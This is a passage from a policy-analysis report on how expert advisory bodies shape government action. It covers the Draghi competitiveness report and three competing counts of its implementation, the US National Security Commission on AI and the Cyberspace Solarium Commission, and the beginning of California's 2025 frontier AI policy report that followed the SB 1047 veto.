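The investment figure attracted the most attention and has caused some confusion. It covers private as well as public investment, but *How Much Do Experts’ Ideas Matter for the European Union’s Political Agenda?*, by the political scientist Vivien Schmidt, describes it as a sum for the EU to borrow. Draghi later put the public share of the original estimate at 24%, or about €190 billion a year. By September 2025 the ECB had raised the annual total to nearly €1,200 billion and the public share to 43%, or about €510 billion, mainly because of defence.

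The economist Daniel Gros (2025), in *The Draghi and Letta Reports*, finds the investment figure the least convincing part of the report. He sees little in the supporting material to justify it and no list of the projects it would fund. The EU already invests at least as large a share of its GDP as the United States, so he thinks Europe may need different investment, not necessarily more. Turner's commission had given its opponents a year to attack its figures before proposing anything. Draghi published his diagnosis and the cost of his proposals on the same day, and critics could reject the cost without engaging with the diagnosis.

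*Dissecting the Draghi Report* (2024), from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, sorted the report into 176 proposals and found that 93 of them, or 53%, needed no new public investment. Another 45 needed a lot.

### Into the Commission's programme

On 17 September 2024, eight days after the launch, von der Leyen published mission letters telling each future commissioner what to work on. De Vries compared the letters with the report. The commissioner for competition would be responsible for a "Clean, Just and Competitive Transition", and the climate commissioner for "Clean Growth" as well as climate. Another was given "Economy and Productivity" and "Simplification". The letters cited Draghi by name, and the one to the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, repeated his point that high energy prices hold back growth.

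Mentioning a proposal in a letter did not commit anyone to much. The Elcano researchers found that the letters mentioned 40 of the 45 most expensive proposals, at least in vague terms, but only 65 of the 93 that needed no new public money.

The timing also makes it hard to say how much Draghi's report changed. Von der Leyen had already made competitiveness a leading theme of her political guidelines in July, and eight days was too little time to redesign a 27-member executive. Her staff may have known what the report would say, since Draghi's team worked in the same institution. As with Britain's healthcare commission, the adviser and the sponsor already largely agreed.

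In January 2025 the Commission published its Competitiveness Compass, the economic plan for its five-year term. Gros counted 15 references to Draghi in it, but they were so general that he could not trace particular measures to the report. The plan did not include Draghi's €800 billion figure. *Draghi-Agenda* (Obinger 2025), written for the Austrian Economic Chamber, summarizes a Deutsche Bank analysis that found the Commission had mostly taken up uncontroversial proposals and had not taken up common debt.

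*Två år efter Draghirapporten* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish review of the evidence, reports the Commission's claim that 90% of the Compass's flagship initiatives come directly from Draghi's most urgent recommendations. This is a share of the Commission's flagships, so it doesn't show how many of Draghi's recommendations the Commission took up. If there were ten flagships, for example, nine based on his recommendations would make 90%, even if the Commission ignored several hundred others.

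Still, the report's influence on the agenda has lasted. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), finds that competitiveness comes first among the Commission's priorities in announcements, proposals and adopted texts. But the Institute for European Policymaking's *How Ursula von der Leyen Sidelined Draghi’s Competitiveness Agenda* argues that Commission documents offer ritual tribute to Draghi without providing the money or measures he asked for.

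### The charge of corporate bias

A list of the 236 contributions became public nine days after the report. Two groups that monitor lobbying analysed the list, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Between the lines* (2024) gives their count. About two-thirds of the contributions (157) came from companies, trade associations and consultancies, including Amazon, the chemical industry's lobby and the Boston Consulting Group. Only 12, or 5%, came from campaign groups, trade unions and organisations of consumers or patients. Olivier Hoedeman of the Observatory said that much of the report read "like a corporate wishlist".

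The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of green groups, was on the list but told Euronews that Draghi's team had not involved it, although it had asked for a meeting. Velina Tchakarova, a consultant in Vienna, said the team had not questioned a single figure from Central or Eastern Europe. According to Soler's *Critics slam Mario Draghi's landmark EU competitiveness report as 'one-sided'*, the Commission replied that Draghi was an independent special adviser and that his methods were "up to him". This reply addressed whether the Commission had interfered, but the critics were complaining about whom Draghi's team had consulted.

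A tally of contributions shows who was consulted but not how much influence they had, since one meeting with the ECB may have mattered more than twenty letters from trade associations. Draghi's later positions are better evidence of influence, but they are mixed. In his 2025 speech he called for a radical simplification of the EU's data protection law, which he described as one of European companies' clearest demands, and for a pause to the rules for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. But he also asked for tougher joint supervision of energy traders, whose profits had soared, and criticized an electricity pricing system that he said gave "rents to many vested interests".

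The complaint damages a single-author report more than it would a commission's. The employers' lobby that Turner used to work for had a large part in the pensions debate, but a trade unionist also signed the whole plan. No union leader or environmentalist had to approve Draghi's text, so people who distrusted his sources had no reassurance beyond his own reputation.

### Three organisations, three rates

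The European Policy Innovation Council (EPIC), a think tank, published the first widely quoted count of the recommendations the EU had carried out. It divided the report into 383 recommendations, weighted them equally, and compared each one with what the EU had adopted. In September 2025 it found that the EU had carried out 43, or 11.2%. According to Eunews (2025), the EU had partly carried out another 20.1%, and 46% were in progress.

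In *The 11% that shook Brussels* (2025), EPIC's director, Nestoras, defended the exercise against some critics who said that one year was too soon and others who said that treating all recommendations alike ignored their importance. Nestoras replied that the first figure was a baseline and that the trend would matter more. The share of recommendations fully carried out rose by 3.9 percentage points between September 2025 and January 2026 but by only 0.6 in the next six months, according to Xinhua's *Europe's drive for competitiveness gets tougher two years after Draghi report* (2026).

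Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, reached a much higher overall rate of 30% in *Implementing the Draghi Report* (2026), which covers EU and national measures up to 1 May 2026. Its researchers used an AI tool to extract 567 recommendations: 177 general ones and the 390 detailed ones beneath them. They scored each detailed recommendation by how closely the adopted measures matched its wording, and rated its legal difficulty from 1 (a Commission policy paper) to 5 (a change to the EU treaties). Each general recommendation's score is the average of the detailed ones under it, with the legally difficult ones counting for more.

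The third count came from the Joint European Disruptive Initiative (JEDI), which promotes European technology. It scores what governments and the EU have executed and ignores announcements. In September 2026 JEDI put the rate at 26% and found that the EU had completed none of 30 key policies, according to Vasques in *EU falls short on Draghi reform agenda, new report shows*.

| Count | Date | What it covers | Fully carried out | Overall result |
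|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | September 2025 | 383 recommendations, equally weighted | 43 (11.2%) | 31% fully or partly |
| EPIC | July 2026 | The same 383 | 15.7% | 41% fully or partly |
| Institut Montaigne | 1 May 2026 | 567 recommendations, weighted by legal difficulty | 3% of the harder reforms | 30% |
| JEDI | September 2026 | Execution, including 30 key policies | None of the 30 key policies | 26% |

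### Why the rates differ

Most of the gap between 16% and 30% seems to come from how partly implemented recommendations are counted. EPIC's headline figure excludes them, and in July 2026 they made up about 26% of the total. Counting each as half would raise EPIC's rate from 15.7% to 28.5%, close to the other two. JEDI must also count partial progress, since it reports 26% even though no key policy is complete. The methods differ in other ways too, so the close agreement may be partly coincidence.

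The researchers also disagree about how many recommendations there are. Elcano counted 176, close to Institut Montaigne's 177 general recommendations, while EPIC counted 383, close to Institut Montaigne's 390 detailed ones. A law that satisfies a general recommendation may satisfy, for example, only two of the five detailed ones under it.

They also differ in what they cover. According to Díez Catalán's article *The Draghi report, two years on*, on the Spanish central bank's blog, EPIC's data leave out governance and human capital. Governance includes the proposals on vetoes, so the EU's failure to act on those does not lower EPIC's rate. Institut Montaigne includes governance but measures only whether the EU has adopted the right texts. It would mark a recommendation to create a fund as complete once the law creating the fund passed, even if the fund had hardly any money and had invested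 none of it.

The French study, by Institut Montaigne, is the most useful for judging whether the EU follows advice that is hard to carry out, because it separates the easy measures from the hard ones. It attributes two-thirds of the progress to steps that the Commission could take alone, such as new guidance on state subsidies. Of the more ambitious reforms, which need the agreement of both the Parliament and the member states, the EU had fully carried out 3%, mostly in defence. It had carried out none of the reforms that would shift power from national governments, such as common debt and fewer vetoes.

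The institute nevertheless concludes that Europe is roughly on schedule, because Draghi's deadlines averaged 33 months, EU laws usually take more than three years, and at least 40% of the recommendations that needed legislation were under negotiation in spring 2026. It forecasts an implementation rate of 60% by the end of 2027. This is possible, but by May 2026 the EU had used three-fifths of the average time and finished the easiest part. Member states would have about 20 months to pass many laws they had not yet agreed on. The institute sees no formal prospect of action on a quarter of the agenda.

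The Commission has proposed two important parts of Draghi's plan for capital markets. In June 2025 it proposed making it easier for banks to package and sell their loans, and in December 2025 it proposed giving the EU's markets regulator more direct power. Both proposals were still in negotiation in September 2026, according to Colliander.

### Urgency and defence

In the Spanish article, Luis Díez Catalán tried to explain which parts of the report had made progress. He grouped the 176 proposals into nine areas and scored each area for its likely effect on the economy. He then compared these scores with Elcano's 2024 ratings of political feasibility and EPIC's implementation figures.

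Díez Catalán concludes that the EU acts where its members share a sense of urgency. In defence, the urgency came from doubts about whether President Trump would protect Europe. Neither feasibility nor potential impact predicted progress. Elcano had rated defence the hardest area, yet the share of defence measures that the EU had carried out fully or partly rose from 22% in September 2025 to 53% in July 2026. The EU made little progress on education and skills, which were among the easiest areas. Energy and critical raw materials had the highest potential impact, but the EU had carried out nearly 40% of the measures on raw materials and barely 1% of those on energy. Cost did not explain the differences either, because more than half of the proposals needed no new public investment.

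The finding about defence is convincing, though the size of the change is uncertain. Colliander, who also uses EPIC's data, reports a rise from 14.3% to 78.6%. That would fit a rise from 2 to 11 of 14 measures, so Díez Catalán is probably using a broader category. Either way, the figures are based on a small number of decisions.

Urgency is weaker as a general explanation. Implementation data exist for only six of the nine areas, and Díez Catalán did not measure urgency separately. He inferred it largely from what had moved, which makes the theory hard to disprove. Energy also fits the theory poorly. War in the Middle East had pushed up fuel prices again, and the EU's trade deficit in energy reached €101 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Few problems were more pressing, but only one of EPIC's 83 energy measures was complete. His explanation may depend mostly on the urgency being shared.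 Most member states felt threatened by Russia and abandoned by Washington, whereas a country with cheap electricity has reasons to resist a common market that would raise its prices.

Progress on defence counts in full towards a rate of implementation, but it is also poor evidence of Draghi's influence. Member states created a €150 billion loan scheme for weapons purchases, and the Commission exempted defence spending from its limits on national deficits. Both moves fit Draghi's advice, but governments made them because of Trump and would probably have done much the same without the report.

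### Gros and Schmidt on whether it mattered

In the summer of 2025, Gros and Schmidt each published an article in the *Journal of Common Market Studies* about Draghi's report and a report on the single market by Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister. Gros thinks both reports had little effect, while Schmidt thinks they have already changed European politics.

Gros mainly objects that the reports contain too many messages. Draghi's text often supports both sides of an argument. He praises competition but wants competition policy to serve industrial goals. He would let Chinese imports drive Europe's remaining solar panel makers out of business, even if Chinese subsidies explain the low prices, but would protect car makers with tariffs and perhaps by forcing Chinese investors into joint ventures, a practice the EU has long criticized in China. Draghi gives no clear test for which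 industries are strategic.

Gros also finds no coalition behind the proposals. Neither author shows what compromise would make the reforms attractive to the governments that oppose them, and in his view neither gives a concrete plan for carrying out the reforms.

His models are two earlier documents. In 1985 Lord Cockfield, the commissioner for the single market, proposed removing the remaining barriers at Europe's internal borders and listed about 300 measures to do so. In 1989 a committee under Jacques Delors, then president of the Commission, set out how to create a single currency. Gros says each rested on one idea. Cockfield's was that open borders would increase competition and growth. The Delors committee's was that growth needs stable prices and that an independent central bank is the best way to get them. Member states agreed to pass most single market laws by majority vote, and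 the Delors report became the blueprint for the Maastricht Treaty, which created the euro.

The membership of the Delors committee mattered as much as its argument. It included the governors of all 12 member states' central banks, who stood to lose the most because a single currency would take away their power to set interest rates. One of them, Karl Otto Pöhl of the German Bundesbank, was a well-known sceptic. Once he and the other governors had signed, opponents could hardly argue that the plan was technically unsound, and finance ministers could not expect their own central banks to lead the resistance. Draghi's 2024 report was not signed by the heads of government and finance ministers who would have to give up power under its proposals.

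Cockfield's plan had no such committee, but it was backed by a bargain between governments and by business lobbying. Governments gave up vetoes, and in return the laws took the form of directives, which left each country some freedom in how to apply them. Seventeen heads of large European companies pressed their governments to accept. Gros thinks business would not do this again, because most big industrial firms now make most of their sales outside the EU. Draghi's critics feared that companies had too much influence on him, but the companies he consulted have given him far less political support than their predecessors gave Cockfield.

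Gros's comparison has weaknesses. Cockfield's list was nearly as long as EPIC's version of Draghi's, so a large number of recommendations can't by itself make a report fail. But Cockfield's recommendations shared a purpose and a deadline, the end of 1992. Cockfield and Delors were also serving members of the Commission, with staff, budgets and years in office to push their plans through, while Draghi had no post after he delivered his report. Gros also chose two successes, but the Werner report of 1970 had a single aim too, monetary union within ten years, and the attempt collapsed in the currency turmoil of the 1970s.

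Schmidt instead judges the influence of expert ideas by whether they give people a convincing story about what has gone wrong and circulate widely among officials, specialists and the public. Draghi and Letta consulted hundreds of organisations, learning from the people they met and using the meetings to persuade them. After publication, both men toured Europe to defend their proposals. The reports became the starting point for debate even among people who rejected parts of them, and gave supporters of closer integration an authority to cite. Schmidt thinks this counts as influence whether or not the recommendations ever become law.

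Schmidt's own criticism is that both authors avoided discussing the EU's limits on national deficits and debt. These rules, which governments had only just renewed, restrict the public investment that the reports call for. She suspects that the authors either believed in such rules or saw no hope of changing them against German opposition. Within months Germany had loosened its own constitutional limit on debt to pay for defence and infrastructure, while France and Italy had too much debt to do the same.

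Much of the disagreement comes from conflating influence on the agenda with implementation. Schmidt is right that the reports influenced the agenda, as the mission letters and the Parliament's own research show, and Gros is right that almost none of the costly advice has become policy. They still disagree about Trump's return, which Gros says distracted leaders from economic reform and Schmidt says pushed them to act on some of the reports' ideas. Events since then support both views, because the shock sped up work on defence but progress elsewhere stayed slow.

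One of Gros's forecasts now looks less certain. He did not expect the EU to create a "28th regime" any time soon. This would be an optional set of EU rules that a company could use instead of the laws of 27 countries. In March 2026 the Commission proposed a common type of European company, and the EU's leaders wanted agreement on it by the end of the year. But the proposal covers much less than Draghi asked for, and Parliament was still working on it in September.

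Nestoras suggests that the Commission could have built a coalition more deliberately by putting its main proposals into a single European Competitiveness Act, so that governments could negotiate the trade-offs together instead of one proposal at a time. Institut Montaigne similarly expects the hardest reforms to need a "grand bargain", perhaps without all 27 countries at first. Such a deal would be closer to the British pensions package.

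### Letta's report

Letta's *Much More Than a Market* came out in April 2024, a few months before Draghi's report. The European Council, where the heads of government meet, commissioned it with support from the Belgian government, so Letta's sponsors included all the leaders whose consent the EU would need. He held 400 meetings in 65 cities and seems to have consulted more widely than Draghi. He also wrote more than Draghi about social policy and services, and mentioned the United States and China far less often.

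Letta's central proposal was to rely more on EU regulations, which apply directly in every country, and less on directives, because governments add their own requirements when they turn directives into national law. This would undo part of the compromise that made Cockfield's plan acceptable. Gros found little support for the proposal among member states, and the Commission has not publicly backed it.

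Letta's report had a broader sponsor and a longer consultation than Draghi's, but got much less attention. By early 2025 the *Financial Times* had referred to Draghi's report more than 200 times and to Letta's 50 times. The Compass cites Letta three times. Draghi's fame is the obvious explanation. It probably also helped that he addressed his advice to the Commission, a single body about to write its programme, rather than to 27 governments with different plans.

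### Asking for an update

In January 2026 the EU invited Draghi and Letta to a leaders' retreat on 12 February to discuss how to update their reports to account for the changes brought by Trump's return. In *EU calls back Draghi and Letta to update their reports*, the journalist Robustelli (2026) argued that leaders had ignored the reports and were now making the excuse that the advice had been out of date from the start.

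He has a point about the order of events, since nobody needed new advice to act on common debt or vetoes. But parts of Draghi's report had dated quickly. Its discussion of trade policy focused mainly on competition from China, and by 2025 European exporters were at least as worried about American tariffs. Draghi's estimate of the investment Europe needed had already risen by half.

In spring 2026 the leaders approved a roadmap called "One Europe, One Market", which the presidents of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council signed in April. It sets the end of 2026 as the target for several of the main laws, including those on capital markets and the new type of company. Draghi had asked for such a timetable in his 2025 speech, when he said the single market and the euro had succeeded through clear phases and firm milestones. He had also suggested that smaller groups of willing countries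 go ahead without the rest and borrow together for shared projects.

By May 2026 Draghi was blaming the EU's decision-making process, with its committees that "dilute and delay", more than a lack of ambition among its leaders. In August he launched the Rhine Group with Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe. Its roughly fifty economists, executives and former officials discuss research papers in private and may not reveal who said what. The Rhine Group's *A stronger, more competitive Europe* presents these discussions as a way to turn evidence into action. The legal scholar Alemanno (2026), in *Whose Europe Is Draghi’s Rhine Group Building?*, calls the group a lobby group and objects that its members include serving regulators.

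The members of the Warnock committee who campaigned for its report were trying to win a single vote in one parliament, while Draghi has to persuade 27 governments. His choice of partners is also likely to confirm the suspicions of people who already thought he listened too much to business.

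## The US National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) drafted its own legislation, whereas Mario Draghi left it to the European Commission to turn his advice into draft laws. The NSCAI timed its drafts so that congressional staff could copy the text into Congress's annual defence bill. By the commission's count, Congress enacted 19 of its recommendations before the final report came out. The best-known of these cost little. Congress later spent more on computer chips than the commission had asked for, but it would probably have spent heavily on them anyway.

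### Twelve seats for Congress

Congress created the commission in the defence authorization act for 2019, which President Trump signed in August 2018. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the key lawmaker behind it was Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on emerging threats. The act, as quoted in NSCAI (2020), required the commission to consider how to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence. Like the remit of Britain's healthcare commission, this one left little room to question its premise, in this case that the government should want more AI.

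Lawmakers chose 12 of the 15 members, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one. According to NSCAI's members' page, six congressional committees nominated two members each, usually one for each party. The chair, Eric Schmidt, was a former chief executive of Google nominated by the Republican head of the House Armed Services Committee. The vice chair, Robert Work, was a former deputy secretary of defence chosen by a senior Democrat in the Senate. Four other members were senior people at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The charter provided for about $5 million a year and a staff of 26, according to Simonite's 2021 *Wired* article, *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech*.

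The president could not easily control a body like this. In *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Trump (2018) objected that a commission with 12 congressional appointees could not belong to the executive branch, and said he would treat it as independent.

The appointments also gave the commission useful connections in Congress. The leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, which draft the yearly defence bill, had picked four of the commissioners, including Schmidt and Work. But the Appropriations Committees, which decide how much money agencies actually receive, had picked none.

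### Ready-made law

The final report was originally due in October 2020, and Congress later extended the deadline. The commissioners did not want to hold back their advice until the final report. They published two reports in 2019, and in the spring of 2020 NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* promised new proposals every quarter, because the technology was moving quickly and Congress was about to start on that year's budget and defence bills. Another interim report, in October 2020, included draft legal text for its proposals.

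The commissioners unanimously approved the final report on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). NSCAI's *Final Report* ran to 756 pages and included "blueprints" of actions for each department, draft laws for Congress and draft executive orders for the president.

Draft text helps because committee aides have only a few weeks to prepare a bill and cannot easily turn "the Pentagon should hire more technologists" into legal language. Writing it also forces a commission to decide who must do what, which it can avoid when giving general advice. The defence bill is one of the few that Congress reliably passes each year, so a proposal that misses it one year can go into the next. Trump vetoed the bill that contained the 19 recommendations, for reasons unrelated to the commission, but Congress overrode him and it became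 law.

A defence authorization act can create an office, change who reports to whom, order a study or authorize spending, but the money comes from separate appropriations acts. A commission that relies on the defence bill will therefore do best with recommendations that need little money.

### The advice and its price

In the *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for making chips, and expected the eventual bill to reach hundreds of billions.

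In NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, the $40 billion seems to be a yearly figure for 2026, made up of $32 billion for civilian agencies and $8 billion for the Pentagon. The lines for chips add up to $34 billion over five years.

| Proposal | Commission's estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the vice president | $2 million a year | No president created it |
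| Digital Service Academy to train technologists for government | $40 million to start | None has opened |
| Civilian AI research | $2 billion in 2022, doubling each year to $32 billion in 2026 | Roughly $3 billion in 2025 |
| National Technology Foundation (overlaps with civilian research) | $1 billion in 2022, rising to $20 billion in 2026 | Not created; the National Science Foundation got a technology directorate |
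| Chip factories and research | About $34 billion over five years | $52 billion, enacted in 2022 |

The commission also wanted to make immigration easier for highly skilled workers and to work with allies to control exports of advanced chipmaking equipment. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but it wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to ask Russia and China to make the same commitment.

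### Nineteen recommendations

The figure of 19 comes from the commission, though ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that its closing statement said "over 19". One recommendation made the head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center report directly to the deputy secretary of defence. Another used an existing exchange programme to bring in AI specialists from technology companies. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), which relied on a former spokesperson for the commission, also lists tests of recruits' computational thinking, training for human resources staff and some funding for civilian AI research.

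The defence act for 2022 included more of the commission's recommendations. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) found "several" but did not give a total, and nobody seems to have published a full independent count. Congress had taken the 19 recommendations from reports that preceded the final one, so dividing 19 by the more than 60 that GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report* attributes to the final report would not give a meaningful adoption rate.

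The 2022 act also required the secretary of defence to tell Congress whether the Pentagon would carry out each of the final report's recommendations that concerned it. Stanford HAI explains that the secretary had to supply a plan for each one or say why it was inadvisable or infeasible. By contrast, Britain's government could accept 44 recommendations on AI in healthcare and leave the details for later.

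Money doesn't explain every failure. The Technology Competitiveness Council would have cost less than almost anything else on the list, but it would have taken influence over technology policy from the National Security Council and other White House offices.

### Did the commission bring about the CHIPS Act?

In August 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories, $13 billion for research and related programmes, and a 25% tax credit for investment, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2024). This was by far the largest spending that matched the commission's advice.

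The commission can claim some credit for the CHIPS legislation. It made recommendations on chips in March 2020, three months before senators introduced the first CHIPS bill. It also gave supporters in both parties a national security argument, that most of the world's best chips came from a single plant 110 miles from China.

By the time of the final report, Congress had already authorized the main programmes and only had to fund them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI* (2021) treats the commission's advice as a request for that money. The day the report came out, SIA's *AI Commission Calls for Federal Investments in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Research* (2021) welcomed the $35 billion the commission called for and linked it to full funding of the existing bill. The chip industry was lobbying hard, and a chip shortage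 was stopping car production lines.

Congress also divided the money differently, which suggests that it was not working from the commission's plan. The commission proposed $34 billion, of which $15 billion, or 44%, was for manufacturing grants and most of the rest was for research. In the law, grants made up 75% of the money. The commission probably made the act slightly easier to pass, but there is little sign that it changed the act's contents.

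The same act authorized large funding increases for the National Science Foundation, which had no comparable industry supporting it. In AAU's *Letter from National Security Leaders to Administration and Congressional Leadership*, a group that included two former heads of the Pentagon asked for the $16 billion that the act had authorized for 2025. The foundation got about $9 billion.

### Commissioners with money in AI

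The commission recommended that the Pentagon build a platform for AI projects using "a pool of vetted cloud companies". Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sold cloud computing and were competing for Pentagon contracts, including one worth $10 billion. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Simonite that the commission was "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body" writing legislation from the sidelines.

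Schmidt attracted the most criticism. He stayed on the board of Google's parent company until 2019 and invested in Rebellion Defense, a Pentagon contractor. CNBC (2022) found that he had made a handful of direct investments in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission, but found no indication that he had broken ethics rules or the law. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported that the commission was asked to help find people for Schmidt to meet privately in China. The request came while he was warning lawmakers about Chinese AI.

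The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, replied that most commissioners did not come from the technology industry, that lawmakers and agencies had appointed them, and that they had consulted hundreds of companies and academics. Schmidt's spokesperson said Schmidt was there for his expertise and that Pentagon lawyers had reviewed his ethics paperwork. Few people outside the big companies had built AI systems on a large scale, so a commission without people from those companies would have known less about its subject.

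This is a good reason to have industry members, but it does not explain why the chair needed to keep making AI investments while he served. The public also could not judge the conflict because, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the government withheld all 38 pages of his financial disclosure. Rules on new investments and public disclosure could have dealt with both problems while still letting the commission use his expertise.

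By Calvert's reasoning, these executives' support for strict limits on AI would have been more informative than their support for spending on it. The commission recommended risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems and a task force to consider legal restrictions. But EPIC complained in *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021) that the commission proposed no binding limits. The executives' interests may have been part of the reason, though the remit from Congress also weighed against proposing such limits.

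### Behind closed doors

The commission held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings in private before EPIC sued it in September 2019. The commission's lawyers argued that it was not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this argument in December. He compared the government's invitation not to read the act literally to "a stranger offering candy to a child" (quoted in EPIC's *VICTORY*, 2019).

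The commission then argued that because it was an agency under that law, it could not also be an advisory committee, which must announce its meetings and open them to the public. On 1 June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) ruled that it could be both. The parties settled in July 2021.

The *Final Report* says the commission was committed to transparency and lists five public sessions, 700 pages of published drafts and more than 2,500 pages released on request. It does not mention that a court had ordered the commission to follow both laws. The commissioners still agreed unanimously nine months after the second ruling, so there is little evidence that openness made their work harder.

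### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

The act that created the AI commission also created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to advise on defending the country from cyberattacks. Senator Angus King, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, chaired it while serving in Congress. Senator Ben Sasse, another member, sponsored its recommendations and steered them through Congress, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2020).

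The Cyberspace Solarium Commission published its main report in March 2020, with 82 recommendations. By the end of that year Congress had agreed to create a Senate-confirmed national cyber director with an office in the White House. The AI commission never got its own White House body. The comparison suggests that having legislators who can defend a proposal while colleagues bargain over the bill helps, although cybersecurity was also a more familiar problem than AI.

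Having legislators as authors does not guarantee that a report's recommendations will be carried out. Members of the House Armed Services Committee ran a separate Future of Defense Task Force (2023), which judged that Congress and the government had fully or nearly carried out only 14 of its 55 recommendations, though they had at least started on another 34.

The Solarium commission closed as a government body in late 2021 and became a non-profit project, CSC 2.0, with funding mainly from FDD. Each year it publishes an implementation rate. The most recent figures, from October 2025, appear in CSC 2.0's *Annual Assessments*:

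| Status of the 82 recommendations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 48% | 35% |
| Nearing implementation | 32% | 34% |
| On track | 12% | 17% |
| The rest | 8% | 14% |

Nearly a quarter of the fully implemented recommendations lost that status within a year. CSC 2.0 blames cuts to cyber diplomacy and science programmes, and a lack of stable leadership at agencies such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The national cyber director's office still exists, but the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) lists strengthening its legal authority as its first recommendation.

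A single count, such as the AI commission's 19, cannot show such losses. The Solarium scores come from people with an interest in them, since Mark Montgomery was the original commission's executive director. People who want to show that their work succeeded have little reason to invent a fall of 13 points, but they were also asking for more money, which might have given them a reason to exaggerate it.

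### What was left by 2026

The AI commission shut down on 1 October 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private organisation funded in part by a Schmidt family fund. Bajraktari was its chief executive and Work sat on its board. SCSP has concentrated on new advice about competition with China, and Fortune (2025) reported in June that leading AI companies were at its events in Washington.

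Some of the commission's successes have since been undone. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the Joint AI Center into a larger office that still reported to the deputy secretary, but in August 2025 it moved that office under its research chief. The National Semiconductor Technology Center, which the commission had backed, is also in trouble. *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center*, from rebuilding.tech, says the government dismissed two-thirds of the staff overseeing its chip research programmes, and in August 2025 the Commerce Department took back $7.4 billion from the non-profit that ran the centre.

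The tax credit for chip factories has lasted better. Congress raised it from 25% to 35% in 2025, though only for projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. Export controls on chipmaking equipment, which Washington tightened sharply in October 2022, remain central to American policy. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, much as the commission had proposed, though Russia made no such commitment. Many other people had argued for both policies, so the commission can claim only part of the credit.

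SCSP has since run its own commission, on fusion energy. A sitting senator, Maria Cantwell, was one of the commission's chairs, according to SCSP's *Bipartisan Commission Releases Final Report*.

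## The California report on frontier AI policy, 2025

The US National Security Commission on AI drafted laws for Congress to copy, but the three experts whom California's governor, Gavin Newsom, consulted on frontier AI in 2024 declined to argue for or against any bill. State senator Scott Wiener still turned many of their principles into legislation about three weeks after their final report, and Newsom signed the resulting law, SB 53, in September 2025. But the law left out most of the outside checks on AI companies that the experts had called essential.

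### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed an earlier and tougher bill by Wiener, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut their models down, and undergo outside audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee compliance. The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition to the bill.

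Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

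Newsom asked three people to help design better rules: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley. Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", as quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

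### Sixty comments

The three co-leads and a team of scholars, mostly from their own institutions, published a draft in March 2025 and invited comments. They received more than 60, with at least a quarter each from academics, businesses and civil society groups. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June.

Some commenters wanted precise definitions of terms such as "adverse event". Others doubted that the state had the expertise to regulate AI. In response, the team discussed protecting whistleblowers who are not employees, and argued more firmly against using computing power alone to decide which models to regulate. It also stressed that the state should define reportable incidents narrowly at first, so that officials would not receive more reports than they could handle.

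The team also added new evidence of danger. In April OpenAI had written that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that they were needed. When Wiener announced his amendments in July, he quoted the passage that introduced this evidence.

### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

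Frontier AI had caused little documented large-scale harm by 2025, so Bommasani and colleagues looked for lessons in other industries' histories. Researchers had warned of weak computer security by 1976, but the internet's designers kept technical conventions that suited a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's program spread to 5–10% of connected machines within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, its weaknesses were very hard to remove. The team concluded that the chance to build safety into frontier AI may not last.

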